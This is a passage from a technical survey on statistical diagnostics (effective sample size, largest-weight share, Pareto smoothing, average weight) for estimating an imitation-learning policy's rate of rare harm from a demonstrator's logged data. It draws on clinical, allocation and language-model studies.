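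*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (McClean, Levis and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the treatment plan at every step instead. If a patient would have received the target treatment anyway, the plan changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips the patient to the target treatment with a probability that depends on the patient's history so far. This probability can be zero wherever the data contain no examples of the target treatment, so the plan can be evaluated without them. With suitable weights, the plan's effect remains identifiable however badly positivity fails, provided the analyst has measured the common causes of treatment and later events.

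To apply this to imitation, suppose the learner always has one preferred action in each state, and the demonstrator takes that action with probability $q$. The flip policy starts from the demonstrator's choice and switches to the learner's with probability $f$, so it takes the learner's action with probability

$$q+(1-q)\,f$$

If $f=q(1-q)$, as with overlap weights, the policy never takes an action the demonstrator would not, so it can reach only states the demonstrator can reach.

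This still changes the question, but McClean and colleagues show that such plans use only information available at the time, so someone could carry them out. An engineer could deploy the flip policy itself, and the estimate would then describe the deployed system, but a demonstrator, or a reliable model of one, would have to be available during operation. If the engineer deploys the learner alone, the estimate does not cover what the learner does when its preferred action has no support in the log.

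Flip policies do not remove the curse of horizon either. With overlap weights, the policy takes the learner's action at most twice as often as the demonstrator does at any one step, but over 20 steps the ratio of their probabilities for a whole episode could approach one million.

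## Effective sample size and tests of the weights

Before trusting a weighted estimate of harm, an engineer can check the weights with several standard statistical tests, which some software runs automatically. These tests work well when a few episodes dominate the estimate. But they use only the weights of logged episodes, so most of them give a reassuring result when the harmful episodes are missing from the log.

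### Counting effective samples

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced *effective sample size* (ESS) in 1965, for surveys in which some respondents count more than others. A simple derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers. Suppose $n$ independent measurements $Z_i$ each have variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum w_iZ_i}{\sum w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum w_i^2}{(\sum w_i)^2}$$

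An ordinary average of $m$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}$$

where CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Equal weights give an ESS of $n$, and a single nonzero weight gives an ESS of 1.

For exact importance weights, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ approaches the chi-squared divergence as the log grows. In the running example that divergence is 0.98, so 1,000 episodes should have an ESS of about 505, but a log of this size almost never has that ESS. If it contains no visit to $B$, every weight is 0.99, the ESS is 1,000, and the estimated harm is zero. If it contains one visit, one weight is 100 and the other 999 are 0.99. The ESS is then 108 and the estimated harm is 0.10, ten times the true rate.

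The first case happens about 90% of the time, so the engineer usually gets a perfect ESS from a log with no information about $B$, and a high ESS therefore cannot establish overlap. When the log does reveal the danger, the ESS is poor.

*Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) gives a more extreme case from causal inference. When treated and untreated patients have nothing in common, a correct propensity model gives every patient a probability of 1 of receiving the treatment they received, so every inverse-probability weight is 1 and the ESS equals $n$. In simulations with 500 patients, Hofstede gradually moved the two groups apart. One version of the ESS fell at first, as it should, but then rose and reached $n$ when almost no overlap remained.

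### What the formula leaves out

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, compare the formula with the quantity it is supposed to approximate:

$$n\cdot\frac{\text{variance of a plain average over } n \text{ learner episodes}}{\text{variance of the weighted estimate from } n \text{ logged episodes}}$$

The effective sample size for an estimate is the number of learner episodes that would give the same precision. For the harm rate in the running example it is about 10, so even the large-sample figure of 505 is about fifty times too high.

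The discrepancy comes from the derivation for importance sampling, which the statistician Augustine Kong began in 1992. It ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate and then applies two Taylor approximations. The second one drops the term

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(W-\mathbb{E}_\pi[W])\,(h-d_\pi(B))^2\bigr]$$

which is large when unusual outcomes tend to occur in episodes with large weights. Rare harms in places a careful demonstrator avoids fit that description very well. In the running example, the dropped term accounts for 98% of the variance.

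Without this term, the formula no longer contains $h$. Kong and two co-authors considered that an advantage because one number then serves for every quantity. Elvira and colleagues object that the same weighted sample can be suitable for one quantity and disastrous for another. For example, suppose an engineer replaces the careful demonstrator with a sampler that enters $B$ in half of its episodes. The large-sample ESS rises only from 505 to 510. But 1,000 episodes from this sampler estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 25,000 learner episodes would, while the demonstrator's log is only as precise as 10 learner episodes.

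The formula also always gives a value between 1 and $n$, although the true value would be above $n$ for this sampler and can be zero where the weights have infinite variance. A low ESS does not prove that an estimate is bad. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution, the formula overstated the true value whenever the sampling distribution was off-centre, but sometimes understated it when the sampling distribution was too wide.

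Even a correct ESS may not be enough, because it compares the log with running the learner, which is a slow way to measure rare harms. If the learner behaved exactly like the running example's demonstrator, all weights would be 1 and the ESS of 1,000 episodes would correctly be 1,000, but most such logs would still contain no harm.

One remedy is to bring harm back into the formula. Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing each weight $w_i$ with $w_i\lvert h_i\rvert$. In the running example, this version simply counts the logged visits to $B$. Hofstede recommends a *targeted ESS*, which estimates both variances in the definition for the quantity of interest. Applied to harm, a basic version is

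$$n\cdot\frac{\overline{h^2W}-\hat H^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(hW)}$$

where the bar is an average over the log. With one logged visit it gives 9, close to the true value of about 10. With no visits, both this formula and the first one reduce to zero divided by zero. An undefined result is more useful than 1,000 here, because nobody would mistake it for good news.

### Other ways to count

Kish's formula belongs to a family that Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, examine:

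$$\mathrm{ESS}_\beta=\Bigl(\sum_i\bar w_i^{\,\beta}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\beta)},\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Setting $\beta=2$ gives Kish's version. The result approaches the *perplexity* of the weights, a measure based on entropy, as $\beta$ approaches 1, and one divided by the largest normalised weight as $\beta$ tends to infinity. Ecologists use the same formulas to measure the effective number of species in a habitat.

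A larger $\beta$ emphasizes the largest weights more. In simulations with 1,000 samples and a normal target distribution, $\beta\approx4$ best matched the true ESS when the sampling distribution was off-centre, and $\beta\approx7.6$ best matched it when the sampling distribution was too narrow. Martino and Elvira therefore suggest values above the usual 2. These simulations concerned the mean of the distribution, not a rare event.

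In the running example with one logged visit, the ESS is 720 using perplexity, 108 using Kish's formula, 24 for $\beta=4$ and 11 for the largest-weight version. The last figure is close to the true value of 10 because all the harm occurs in the episodes with the largest weight. With no logged visit, the weights are equal and every member of the family gives 1,000, because Martino and Elvira require any such measure to equal $n$ when the weights are equal. They warn that equal weights can also arise in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when every sample lies in the same flat tail of the target distribution.

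### Why a small estimated variance proves little

Another common test is to estimate the variance of the weighted estimate from the log and accept the estimate once that variance is below some tolerance. A log with no harm always passes this test, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the problem is not limited to such logs.

For any tolerance $\epsilon$, they show that there is a sample size

$$n\le\epsilon^{-2}\,2^{\,1+\epsilon^{-3}}$$

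at which the estimated variance falls below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-4\epsilon$. This $n$ depends only on the tolerance. It is the same for two nearly identical policies as for two that barely overlap, provided the average of $f^2$ under the learner is at most 1, where $f$ is the quantity being estimated. But the sample size that importance sampling actually needs can be arbitrarily large. For some pairs of policies, the test must therefore be likely to accept an estimate long before it is accurate.

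At $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound on $n$ is about $2\times10^{303}$, far too large to matter directly. The theorem shows that the test is wrong in principle, but the test can also fail in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a constant known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, but comparing the estimates with the known value showed that it was misleading.

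The cause is again that the sample lacks the rare large weights. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, describe the same problem when weighted samples are used to predict how well a statistical model will fit new data. There too, the reported error is too small in the cases where the real error is large.

Chatterjee and Diaconis expect any test that is itself an importance-sampling estimate, including an estimated KL divergence, to have this weakness. They have no proof of this for the self-normalised versions of the variance test, which analysts use more often.

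### The largest weight's share

As an alternative they propose the share of the total weight that belongs to the single heaviest sample:

$$Q_n=\frac{\max_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

If one episode in a thousand has a third of the total weight, an estimate from the next log could easily be very different. One test uses $Q_n$, the largest single weight as a fraction of the total weight in a sample of size $n$. It averages $Q_n$ over many simulated samples and treats $n$ as large enough if the average, $q_n$, is below a threshold such as 0.01. In a problem about random paths on a 10-by-10 grid, $q_n$ was above 0.2 for 1,000 samples and close to zero for 100,000.

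They prove that $q_n$ must become small if the weighted estimates are converging. An engineer would need the converse, but it holds only under extra conditions, and they give a counterexample. In it, the demonstrator chooses uniformly among the numbers 1 to $N$, while the learner chooses $N$ about half the time and otherwise spreads its choices evenly over the rest. The weight is then ½ on every number except $N$, where it is $(N+1)/2$. If $N$ is a million and the log has 1,000 entries, the log almost certainly does not contain $N$. Every logged weight is then ½, so the largest share is 0.001 and the log easily passes the test, even though it is missing the number that the learner chooses about half the time.

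The running example has the same structure, but with 1% of the learner's probability hidden instead of half. A log with no visit to $B$ has a largest share of 0.001 and passes. With one visit, the largest share rises to 0.092 and the log fails. Over many logs of 1,000 episodes, the largest share would average 0.0096, just under the threshold, although about 90% of those logs would give a harm estimate of zero.

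### Fitting the tail of the weights

*Pareto smoothed importance sampling* examines many large weights instead of one. Its main purpose is to improve the estimate, but it also produces a widely used diagnostic. In the 2024 version of their paper, Vehtari and colleagues give these steps for $n$ samples:

1. Take the $M$ largest weights, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2n$ and $3\sqrt n$, rounded down. For 1,000 episodes, $M=94$.
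2. Fit a *generalised Pareto distribution*, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution. Its estimated shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is.
3. Replace the $M$ weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, but let none exceed the largest original weight.
4. Warn the user if $\hat k$ is above a threshold.

A tail with shape $k>0$ has finite moments only below order $1/k$. If $k$ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the normal approximation holds for large enough samples. If $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite and the error of an unsmoothed estimate shrinks only like $n^{k-1}$. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data when $k$ is below 0.5, about 2,200 times as much at 0.7, and ten billion times as much at 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or above, the mean is also infinite.

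Vehtari and colleagues consider a cutoff of 0.5 too strict, though it seems the natural choice. Smoothing gives the estimate finite variance for $k$ between 0.5 and 1, and in their experiments the estimate remained reliable up to about 0.7. For smaller samples the threshold is $1-1/\log_{10}n$, which is 0.67 for 1,000 episodes and 0.5 for 100.

Steering noise gives a simple example. If the learner and the demonstrator both steer with normally distributed noise around the same angle, and the learner's noise is larger, the weights for a single decision have

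$$k=1-\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_\pi^2}$$

where the two $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the demonstrator's and learner's noise. The learner in the earlier example, with 1.5 times the demonstrator's standard deviation, has $k=0.56$, so smoothing should give a usable estimate despite the infinite variance. At twice the standard deviation, $k$ is 0.75 and the warning is appropriate.

The diagnostic can also help when the weights have an upper limit. If that limit is far above anything in the sample, the weights behave in practice as though they had no limit, and $\hat k$ can be high even though the true variance is finite. Vehtari and Bockting point out that the samples then do not show where the tail ends. For some of their error estimates, they use other knowledge to set a largest plausible value. An engineer who knows both policies' action probabilities could sometimes do the same,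 for example by calculating the largest possible ratio between them.

Vehtari and colleagues argue that $\hat k$ meets Chatterjee and Diaconis's call for a test that is not itself an importance-sampling estimate. But $\hat k$ can describe a tail only if the log contains part of it. In the running example, when the log contains no visit to $B$, the 94 largest weights all equal 0.99, so there is no tail to fit and no basis for a warning.

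Lowering $\hat k$ does not always make the estimate more accurate. Vehtari and Bockting cite work showing this for a repair method that shifts and rescales the samples to bring $\hat k$ below the threshold. They now use this method with Pareto smoothing only as a check, and report the original estimate.

### Why harm needs its own tail estimate

Harm times weight can have a much heavier tail than the weights alone. Suppose the weights have $k=0.4$, which is below every threshold, and damage is proportional to the weight because the situations the demonstrator avoids most carefully are also the most destructive. Harm times weight then grows with the square of the weight, which doubles the shape parameter to 0.8. An engineer who tested only the weights would accept an estimate of damage that converges too slowly to be useful.

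A high $\hat k$ for the weights can also be too pessimistic. If the largest weights all belong to harmless events, such as an unusual but safe parking manoeuvre, they contribute nothing to harm. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend a separate estimate, $\hat k_h$, for quantities whose size could change the tail.

This procedure is hard to apply to rare yes-or-no harms because most of the products $hW$ are zero. In an earlier version of their paper, Vehtari and colleagues recommend replacing $hW$ with $\sqrt{1+h^2}\,W$ when $h$ can be zero. If $h$ is always 0 or 1, this multiplies the weights of harmful episodes by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged, so the result is nearly the same as $\hat k$ for the weights. If the log contains no harm, the two are identical. An engineer could instead fit the tail to the harmful episodes alone, but that requires dozens of them, and a careful demonstrator's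 log may contain none.

### Weights should average one

ESS, the largest share and $\hat k$ have a common limitation. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes none of them, so they cannot distinguish 1,000 weights of 0.99 from 1,000 weights of 1. That difference matters, because exact importance weights have a known average:

$$\mathbb{E}_E[W]=\sum_{\tau:\,p_E(\tau)>0}p_E(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_E(\tau)}=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\bigl(p_E(\tau)>0\bigr)$$

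The right-hand side is the learner's probability of producing an episode that the demonstrator could also produce. With full overlap it is 1. If 5% of the learner's episodes lie outside the demonstrator's support, the average approaches 0.95 as the log grows. Hofstede calls a version of this the most common check for positivity in causal inference.

The check also detects possible episodes that happen to be missing from the log. If all 1,000 weights are exact and equal 0.99, some episodes with weights above 1 must be missing, since otherwise the true average could not be 1. The shortfall of about 0.01 is the learner's probability of producing those episodes. The earlier method based on safe episodes counted this shortfall as harm, but the check does not show whether the missing episodes are harmful.

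The table compares the tests on the running example and on Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, with 1,000 logged samples in each case.

| | Running example, no visit to $B$ | Running example, one visit | Counterexample, $N$ not logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish ESS | 1,000 | 108 | 1,000 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.001 |
| Average weight | 0.990 | 1.089 | 0.500 |
| Average after self-normalising | 1 | 1 | 1 |

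In the two logs where the important samples are missing, only the average weight gives any sign that they are missing. In the middle column, the average is within one standard error of 1, but the other tests detect the problem.

Self-normalising removes this signal, but it is necessary when the engineer knows the ratios only up to a constant. Chatterjee and Diaconis show how badly it can mislead when the sample is much too small. Suppose nearly all of the learner's episodes would have very large weights, and the engineer estimates the learner's probability of producing an episode with a modest weight. The true probability is close to zero, but a small log contains only modest weights, so the self-normalised estimate is almost certain to be 1. The engineer can avoid this by recording the average weight before normalising.

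Ordinary variation in the weights can also hide a shortfall. To detect a shortfall of 0.01 with 1,000 episodes, at two standard errors, the standard deviation of the weights must be below about 0.16, which corresponds to an ESS of at least 975. A high ESS is therefore still useful, because it means the average is precise enough to test. For a shortfall of 0.001, the ESS would have to be above 999.7, which is unlikely if the two policies differ in any ordinary behavior.

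Small errors in the estimated ratios can also cancel a real gap or create a false one. If an engineer rescales the estimates to average 1, the check passes automatically. Hofstede tested ESS with incorrect propensity scores and found similar problems. Shifting all the scores in one direction barely changed the self-normalised version, and neither version responded when the propensity model had the wrong form.

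The table summarises the tests for a log of demonstrator episodes.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish ESS | A few logged episodes dominating the weights | Missing episodes; whether large weights coincide with harm | Weights, up to a constant |
| ESS for harm | Too few harmful episodes for a precise estimate | Kinds of harm absent from the log; undefined if no harm is logged | Weights and logged harm |
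| Estimated variance | Instability that has already appeared in the log | Rare large weights; zero if no harm is logged | Weights and logged harm |
| Largest weight's share | Dependence on a single episode | Hidden mass, as in the counterexample | Weights, up to a constant; ideally many logs |
| $\hat k$ for the weights | A heavy tail and slow convergence | A tail that has not appeared; harm that grows with the weight | Enough large weights to fit a curve |
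| $\hat k$ for harm times weight | A heavy tail in the harm estimate itself | Unlogged harm; adds little for yes-or-no harm | Many harmful episodes, preferably with severity |
| Average weight | Learner behaviour missing from the log, harmful or not | Gaps smaller than the noise; gaps that errors in the ratios cancel | Accurate, correctly scaled weights before self-normalising |

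## Which diagnostics work for AI policies

The tests in the previous section all start from a set of weights. For AI policies, those weights are often doubtful, and it is not always clear when a logged case counts as matching one of the learner's. Five applied studies show how the tests behave under these conditions. Two use hospital records, two examine language models, and one examines rules for allocating a limited treatment. The studies measure average outcomes rather than rare harms, so some of their methods need changing before they can support a claim about $d_\pi(B)$.

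### How the settings differ

A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, so an engineer with full access to both models can, in principle, calculate exact importance weights. Few medical researchers can do this, because usually nobody records the probability with which a doctor chose a treatment. But language model responses are long, and two that differ early never return to the same state. Robots and patients can reach similar states by different routes, so researchers can compare those states directly.

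| | Language models | Robots and vehicles | Clinical policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's action probabilities | Computable if the demonstrator is a model that reports them | Recorded by some controllers, estimated for people | Almost always estimated |
| Length of an episode | Often hundreds or thousands of tokens | Often hundreds or thousands of steps | Usually a few decisions to a few dozen |
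| Similar states recur | Rarely, because the state is all the text so far | Yes | Yes, after summarising the patient's record |
| Learner's choice of action | Usually random | Random or deterministic | Often deterministic |
| Running the learner to see what it does | Cheap for text, risky for agents with real tools | Cheap in a simulator, risky outside one | Requires a trial |

A deterministic learner always takes the same action in a given state. Its weight on a logged decision is one divided by the demonstrator's probability of the logged action if the learner would take that action too, and zero otherwise. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies policies of this kind, which treat the highest-scoring fraction of a population. Overlap depended on whether the logging policy tended to choose the learner's actions, not on how random it was.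 With a budget to treat 10% of people, a nearly deterministic logging policy that shared the learner's cutoff gave a median ESS of 96% of the sample. One that ranked people the same way but had a different cutoff gave 6%. A learner that copies a very consistent demonstrator can therefore still be evaluated, but the demonstrator's log has little information about any action on which they differ.

### Checking the probabilities first

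Language-model probabilities are less exact in practice than in theory. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people rate chatbots. They computed the probability of a logged response by feeding it back through a model and reading off the probability of each token. One policy was a copy of the model that had written the log, so every weight should have been 1 and the ESS should have been 100%, but the ESS was 26%. Small errors can cause this because they add up over a response. Independent errors of about 8% per token would be enough over 200 tokens.

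Comparing the demonstrator with a copy of itself is a useful test in any setting, because the correct weights are known to be 1. Before weighting a learner's episodes, the engineer can run this test and check that the weights are close to 1. If the demonstrator is human, the engineer can fit two models of the person to separate halves of the log and treat one as the learner. This measures how much noise the fitting adds, but it won't detect an error that both models share.

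Weights can fail much more severely in clinical data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained treatment policies on a Korean stroke registry and tried to evaluate them on 44,894 patients, each with two decisions among six drug combinations. The effective sample size (ESS) was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. Rhee attributes this mainly to the learned policy recommending anticoagulants without a statin much more often than doctors, who prescribed that treatment for 2.5% of patients.

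Those two figures suggest something worse than poor overlap. By the definition of ESS,

$$\Bigl(\sum w_i\Bigr)^2=93.6\sum w_i^2\ \ge\ 93.6\,\bigl(9.8\times10^{14}\bigr)^2$$

so the weights must average at least $2\times10^{11}$. Correct weights average at most 1 over many logs, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. The largest weight also means that the fitted model gave one patient's two treatments a combined probability of about one in $10^{15}$ or less, although the patient received both. Nobody can estimate such a probability from 44,894 people. If both figures describe the same weights, the probability model is badly wrong, and an ESS calculated from it doesn't measure overlap.

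Li measured how much this kind of error matters. With exact probabilities, a low ESS was a fairly good warning of a bad estimate. A randomly chosen unreliable case had a lower ESS than a randomly chosen reliable one 85% of the time. That figure fell to about 50% with estimated probabilities and to 5% with a poor model, so a *high* ESS became the warning sign. This can happen when a crude model gives everyone a similar probability, which makes the weights even where the errors are largest. The share of simple weighted estimates with large errors rose from 6.3% with exact probabilities to between 37% and 63% with estimated ones.

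Doubly robust estimates, which add a model of the outcome, hardly changed in Li's tests. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, found much worse results in a simulation where both the probability model and the outcome model were slightly wrong. Each model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with the correct ones, and ordinary checks gave little reason to doubt either model. With 200 people, the standard doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 13.0, compared with 3.3 for the outcome model alone. With 1,000 people, the outcome model's error fell to 1.7, but the doubly robust error rose to 157 because larger samples were more likely to include an enormous weight.

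The weights in Li's tests could not exceed 50, which probably explains much of the difference. An imitation policy evaluated on a careful human's log is closer to Kang and Schafer's case, because a log without harm leaves the harm model wrong in $B$, and estimates of the human's action probabilities there are little more than guesses.

### What a high effective sample size can justify

Rhee proposes a checklist for clinical studies that requires an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 10% of the sample. Rhee credits this threshold to Kang and Schafer, but their paper does not contain it or mention ESS at all. They do warn that a few extreme weights can ruin an estimate, and they advise against removing the people with those weights, because those people tell us most about the group with missing data.

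A 10% threshold for effective sample size (ESS) is a poor safeguard against rare harm. In the running example, a 1,000-episode log passes whether it has no visits to $B$ (an ESS of 100%) or one (10.8%), but neither log gives a usable estimate of harm.

An analyst can also raise the ESS without gaining any information. Landesberg and Narayan's raw weights had an ESS below 1%. Replacing these with smoother weights, tied to the score that a judge model gave each response, raised the ESS above 80%. The weighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing made the weights more equal, but the log still contained few responses of the kind the other policies usually write.

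ESS has some value before data is collected, because it can help an engineer choose between collection plans. Li found that it ranked the risk of error across different ways of collecting a log, and this held up on two further groups of simulated datasets. It was only a weak guide to which of several policies one could safely evaluate on a *single* log, and the cutoff that separated good cases from bad ones did not carry over between groups. ESS therefore helps much less in the usual imitation learning situation, where there is one demonstrator's log and a few candidate learners.

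Rhee's checklist also includes a test of whether two estimators agree. One was a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10, and the other was *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns to predict a policy's long-term outcomes from the log and uses no weights. With the standard reward, they differed by 0.055, more than the test's tolerance of 0.02. But the estimated improvement over doctors was only 0.0069, so even two estimates that passed could have disagreed about whether the policy helped. Agreement is even less informative about rare harms, because all of these estimators return about zero on a log without harm.

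Good overlap would not have made Rhee's result trustworthy either. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the improvement from 0.0069 to 0.0033, which was compatible with no effect. The original reward had partly measured patients' prognosis instead of their treatment, and no test of the weights can detect a badly chosen outcome like this.

### Measuring coverage where it matters

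Landesberg and Narayan propose measuring coverage directly to detect problems that ESS misses. A response's *surprisal* is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens under the target policy. They define a typical region that contains the 90% of the target's own responses with the lowest surprisal, and *target-typicality coverage* (TTC) is the share of logged responses that fall in this region. TTC ranged from 19% to 49% for policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy.

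They justify the measure with a lower bound on the error of any weighted estimate. For any region,

$$\text{standard error}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the target's and the logging policy's probabilities of being in the region, $\sigma$ is the smallest amount of outcome noise there, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies behave inside it. No adjustment to the weights can get below this limit. When $\beta$ is small, the only remedy is more data from the region.

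They recommend relying on logged data only if TTC is at least 0.70 and the judge's scores have similar distributions under the logging policy and the new one, with a Bhattacharyya affinity of at least 0.85 (identical distributions score 1 and disjoint ones score 0). Only near-copies of the logging policy passed the first test. They also calibrate the judge's cheap scores against a small set of GPT-5 ratings, which they treat as correct, and then check on a sample from each new policy whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If not, the analyst has to recalibrate or not report that policy's level of performance. A deliberately unhelpful policy failed this check because its scores were too high by 0.31.

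The threshold of 0.70 is specific to detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts, and it would not protect against rare harm. In the running example, the learner and the demonstrator behave alike in 99% of episodes, so about 90% of the demonstrator's episodes would fall in the learner's typical region. A judge that scored only harm would give an affinity of 0.996. A log that probably contains no visit to $B$ would therefore pass both gates.

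The underlying bound is still useful if we replace the typical region with $B$. Then $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.0001$, and with 1,000 episodes $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta n}$ is 0.032. This is the standard deviation we found earlier for the harm estimate, and it is three times the true rate. A coverage gate for harm should therefore measure how often logged episodes enter $B$ and the states around it.

The same problem occurs with actions in hospital data. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand et al., 2026) uses 82,480 intensive-care admissions to evaluate rules for deciding every 12 hours whether a patient should leave the unit. A strict rule discharges only patients who pass 15 stability tests, while a permissive one discharges everyone without a severe warning sign. Overlap for a deterministic rule requires that, in every kind of state, doctors sometimes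 took the action the rule prescribes.

Simha and colleagues first counted how many patients received the treatment each rule would have chosen. Both rules had more than 10,000 matches at a typical decision time, and about 60% of decisions agreed. When they counted "keep" and "discharge" decisions separately, they found that nearly all the agreement came from patients who stayed in the unit. The strict rule had no matching discharges, and the permissive rule had 3,476 in the first 12 hours but fewer than ten at each later decision.

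They reported estimates for both rules anyway. Under the strict rule, predicted 90-day mortality was 86.0% (95% interval 83.4% to 89.4%), compared with 20.1% in the records. Under the permissive rule, it was 18.0%. They describe this as a statistically significant improvement but say it needs more clinical investigation before anyone acts on it. The intervals are narrow because they reflect the variability of the fitted model, which had to extrapolate to discharges that almost never happened.

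Most of a driving log is ordinary driving, where a learner and a person choose similar actions, so a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence that they brake alike in emergencies. Engineers should count matches separately for each safety-critical action in each kind of situation. Exact matches are useless for language models because two long responses are almost never identical, but engineers can group responses by the action taken, such as refusing a request or calling a particular tool.

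### When few effective samples remain

*Best-of-N sampling* makes a model write $N$ responses to a prompt and uses a scoring model to pick the best. It is a convenient case for studying overlap because raising $N$ moves the policy steadily further from the original model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to calculate its weights without any token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. If a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's other responses, and there are no ties, its weight is

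$$W=N\,F^{\,N-1}$$

since it wins only if the other $N-1$ responses all score lower. The engineer can estimate $F$ by generating more responses and scoring them.

The test used 3,973 school mathematics problems and revealed whether one logged response to each was correct. With one response per prompt, the ESS was the full 3,973. It dropped to roughly 25 when the scoring model chose among 256 responses, and to roughly 10 with 512. With exact ranks, the formula implies an ESS of $n(2N-1)/N^2$, or about 31 at $N=256$. The reported figure is probably a little lower because the ranks came from a limited pool of responses. The low ESS here comes from a real difference between the policies, so the warning is correct.

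Doubly robust confidence intervals were also less reliable than those from plain weighting. At $N=256$, nominal 95% intervals from plain weighting contained the true accuracy 92% to 95% of the time across six combinations of models. Doubly robust intervals were much narrower but contained it only 75% to 90% of the time.

The study also has a good rule for weak data, which is to use a value of $N$ above 1 only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over the original model, and otherwise to keep the original. In one test where every $N$ above 1 reduced accuracy, choosing the highest doubly robust estimate did harm in 73% of trials. The rule reduced this to 14%, still well above its 5% target. With plain weighting, which gives wider intervals, the rule reduced the rate from 77% to 1%. An engineer who wants to avoid a harmful choice may therefore prefer the less precise estimator.

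Best-of-N also has a guarantee that needs no outcome data. Picking one of $N$ responses cannot make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model, the same kind of ratio cap that a quantilizer satisfies. If the original model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, best-of-256 does so at most 2.6% of the time. This bound may be too loose to be useful, but it holds whatever the ESS is.

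### Which tests to keep

The table gives a verdict on each diagnostic for evaluating an AI policy's rate of rare harm.

| Diagnostic | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for a copy of the demonstrator | Transfers | The right answer is known in every setting |
| Average weight before normalising | Transfers | Can reveal missing episodes and also a broken probability model; noisy for long episodes |
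| Counts of matching actions | Transfers with changes | Count each safety-critical action and region separately; group text by what it does |
| Classifier comparing the two policies | Transfers with changes | Test it on held-out episodes and examine the highest scores, not overall accuracy |
| Typicality coverage | Transfers with changes | Replace the typical region with $B$ and its surroundings |
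| Kish ESS | Transfers with changes | Use it only to reject an estimate, before any smoothing or clipping, and only with credible probabilities |
| ESS and $\hat k$ for harm | Transfers with changes | Both need logged harm, so an undefined result has to count as a failure |
| Fixed cutoffs such as an ESS of 10% | Does not transfer | The right cutoff depends on the log's size and the harm rate in question |
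| ESS after smoothing the weights | Does not transfer | Smoothing raises it without adding coverage |
| Agreement between estimators | Does not transfer | Estimators trained on one log share its gaps |

The diagnostic in the second row is less informative for long sequences. When two language models differ noticeably, nearly all the weights on a log of long responses are tiny, and their average is usually far below 1. The low average correctly indicates that the learner's typical responses are missing from the log, but it doesn't show whether any of those responses are harmful.

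### A procedure for an imitation policy

These tests are most useful in a fixed order, because some of them are meaningless if an earlier one fails.

1. **Define harm before looking at the learner's results.** Write down $B$, a wider margin of near misses around it, the harm rate that would be acceptable, and whether that rate is per step or per episode. Set aside evaluation episodes before training. In Li's tests, evaluating policies on data that had played no part in fitting them reduced the size of the bias by 58% to 92%.

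2. **Count the demonstrations in $B$ and in the margin.** Count independent episodes, because a hundred consecutive steps of one near miss are still one near miss. Within the margin, also count how often the demonstrator took the action the learner would take.

3. **Compare the learner's states with the demonstrator's.** Run the learner in a simulator or under supervision, and train a classifier to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Keep each episode entirely in the training half or the test half, since neighbouring states are nearly identical. The *unsupported mass* is the share of the learner's held-out episodes that contain a state the classifier confidently assigns to the learner, or that enter a part of the margin with too few demonstrations.

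4. **Test the probabilities, then the weights.** Start with the copy of the demonstrator and the average weight. If both are satisfactory, calculate the ESS for harm, and $\hat k$ if enough harmful episodes exist, before clipping anything.

5. **Report the unsupported mass and a bound.** The upper bound on harm adds the unsupported mass to the harm in well-covered states, as in the worst-case bounds described earlier, with an allowance for sampling error in both.

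The second step is often enough to decide the question. With $k$ logged harmful episodes, the relative standard error of a harm estimate is at best about $1/\sqrt k$, even if every weight is exact. Reducing the error to 20% therefore requires about 25 harmful episodes. In the running example, the demonstrator would need about 250,000 episodes to produce that many, while the learner would need about 2,500.

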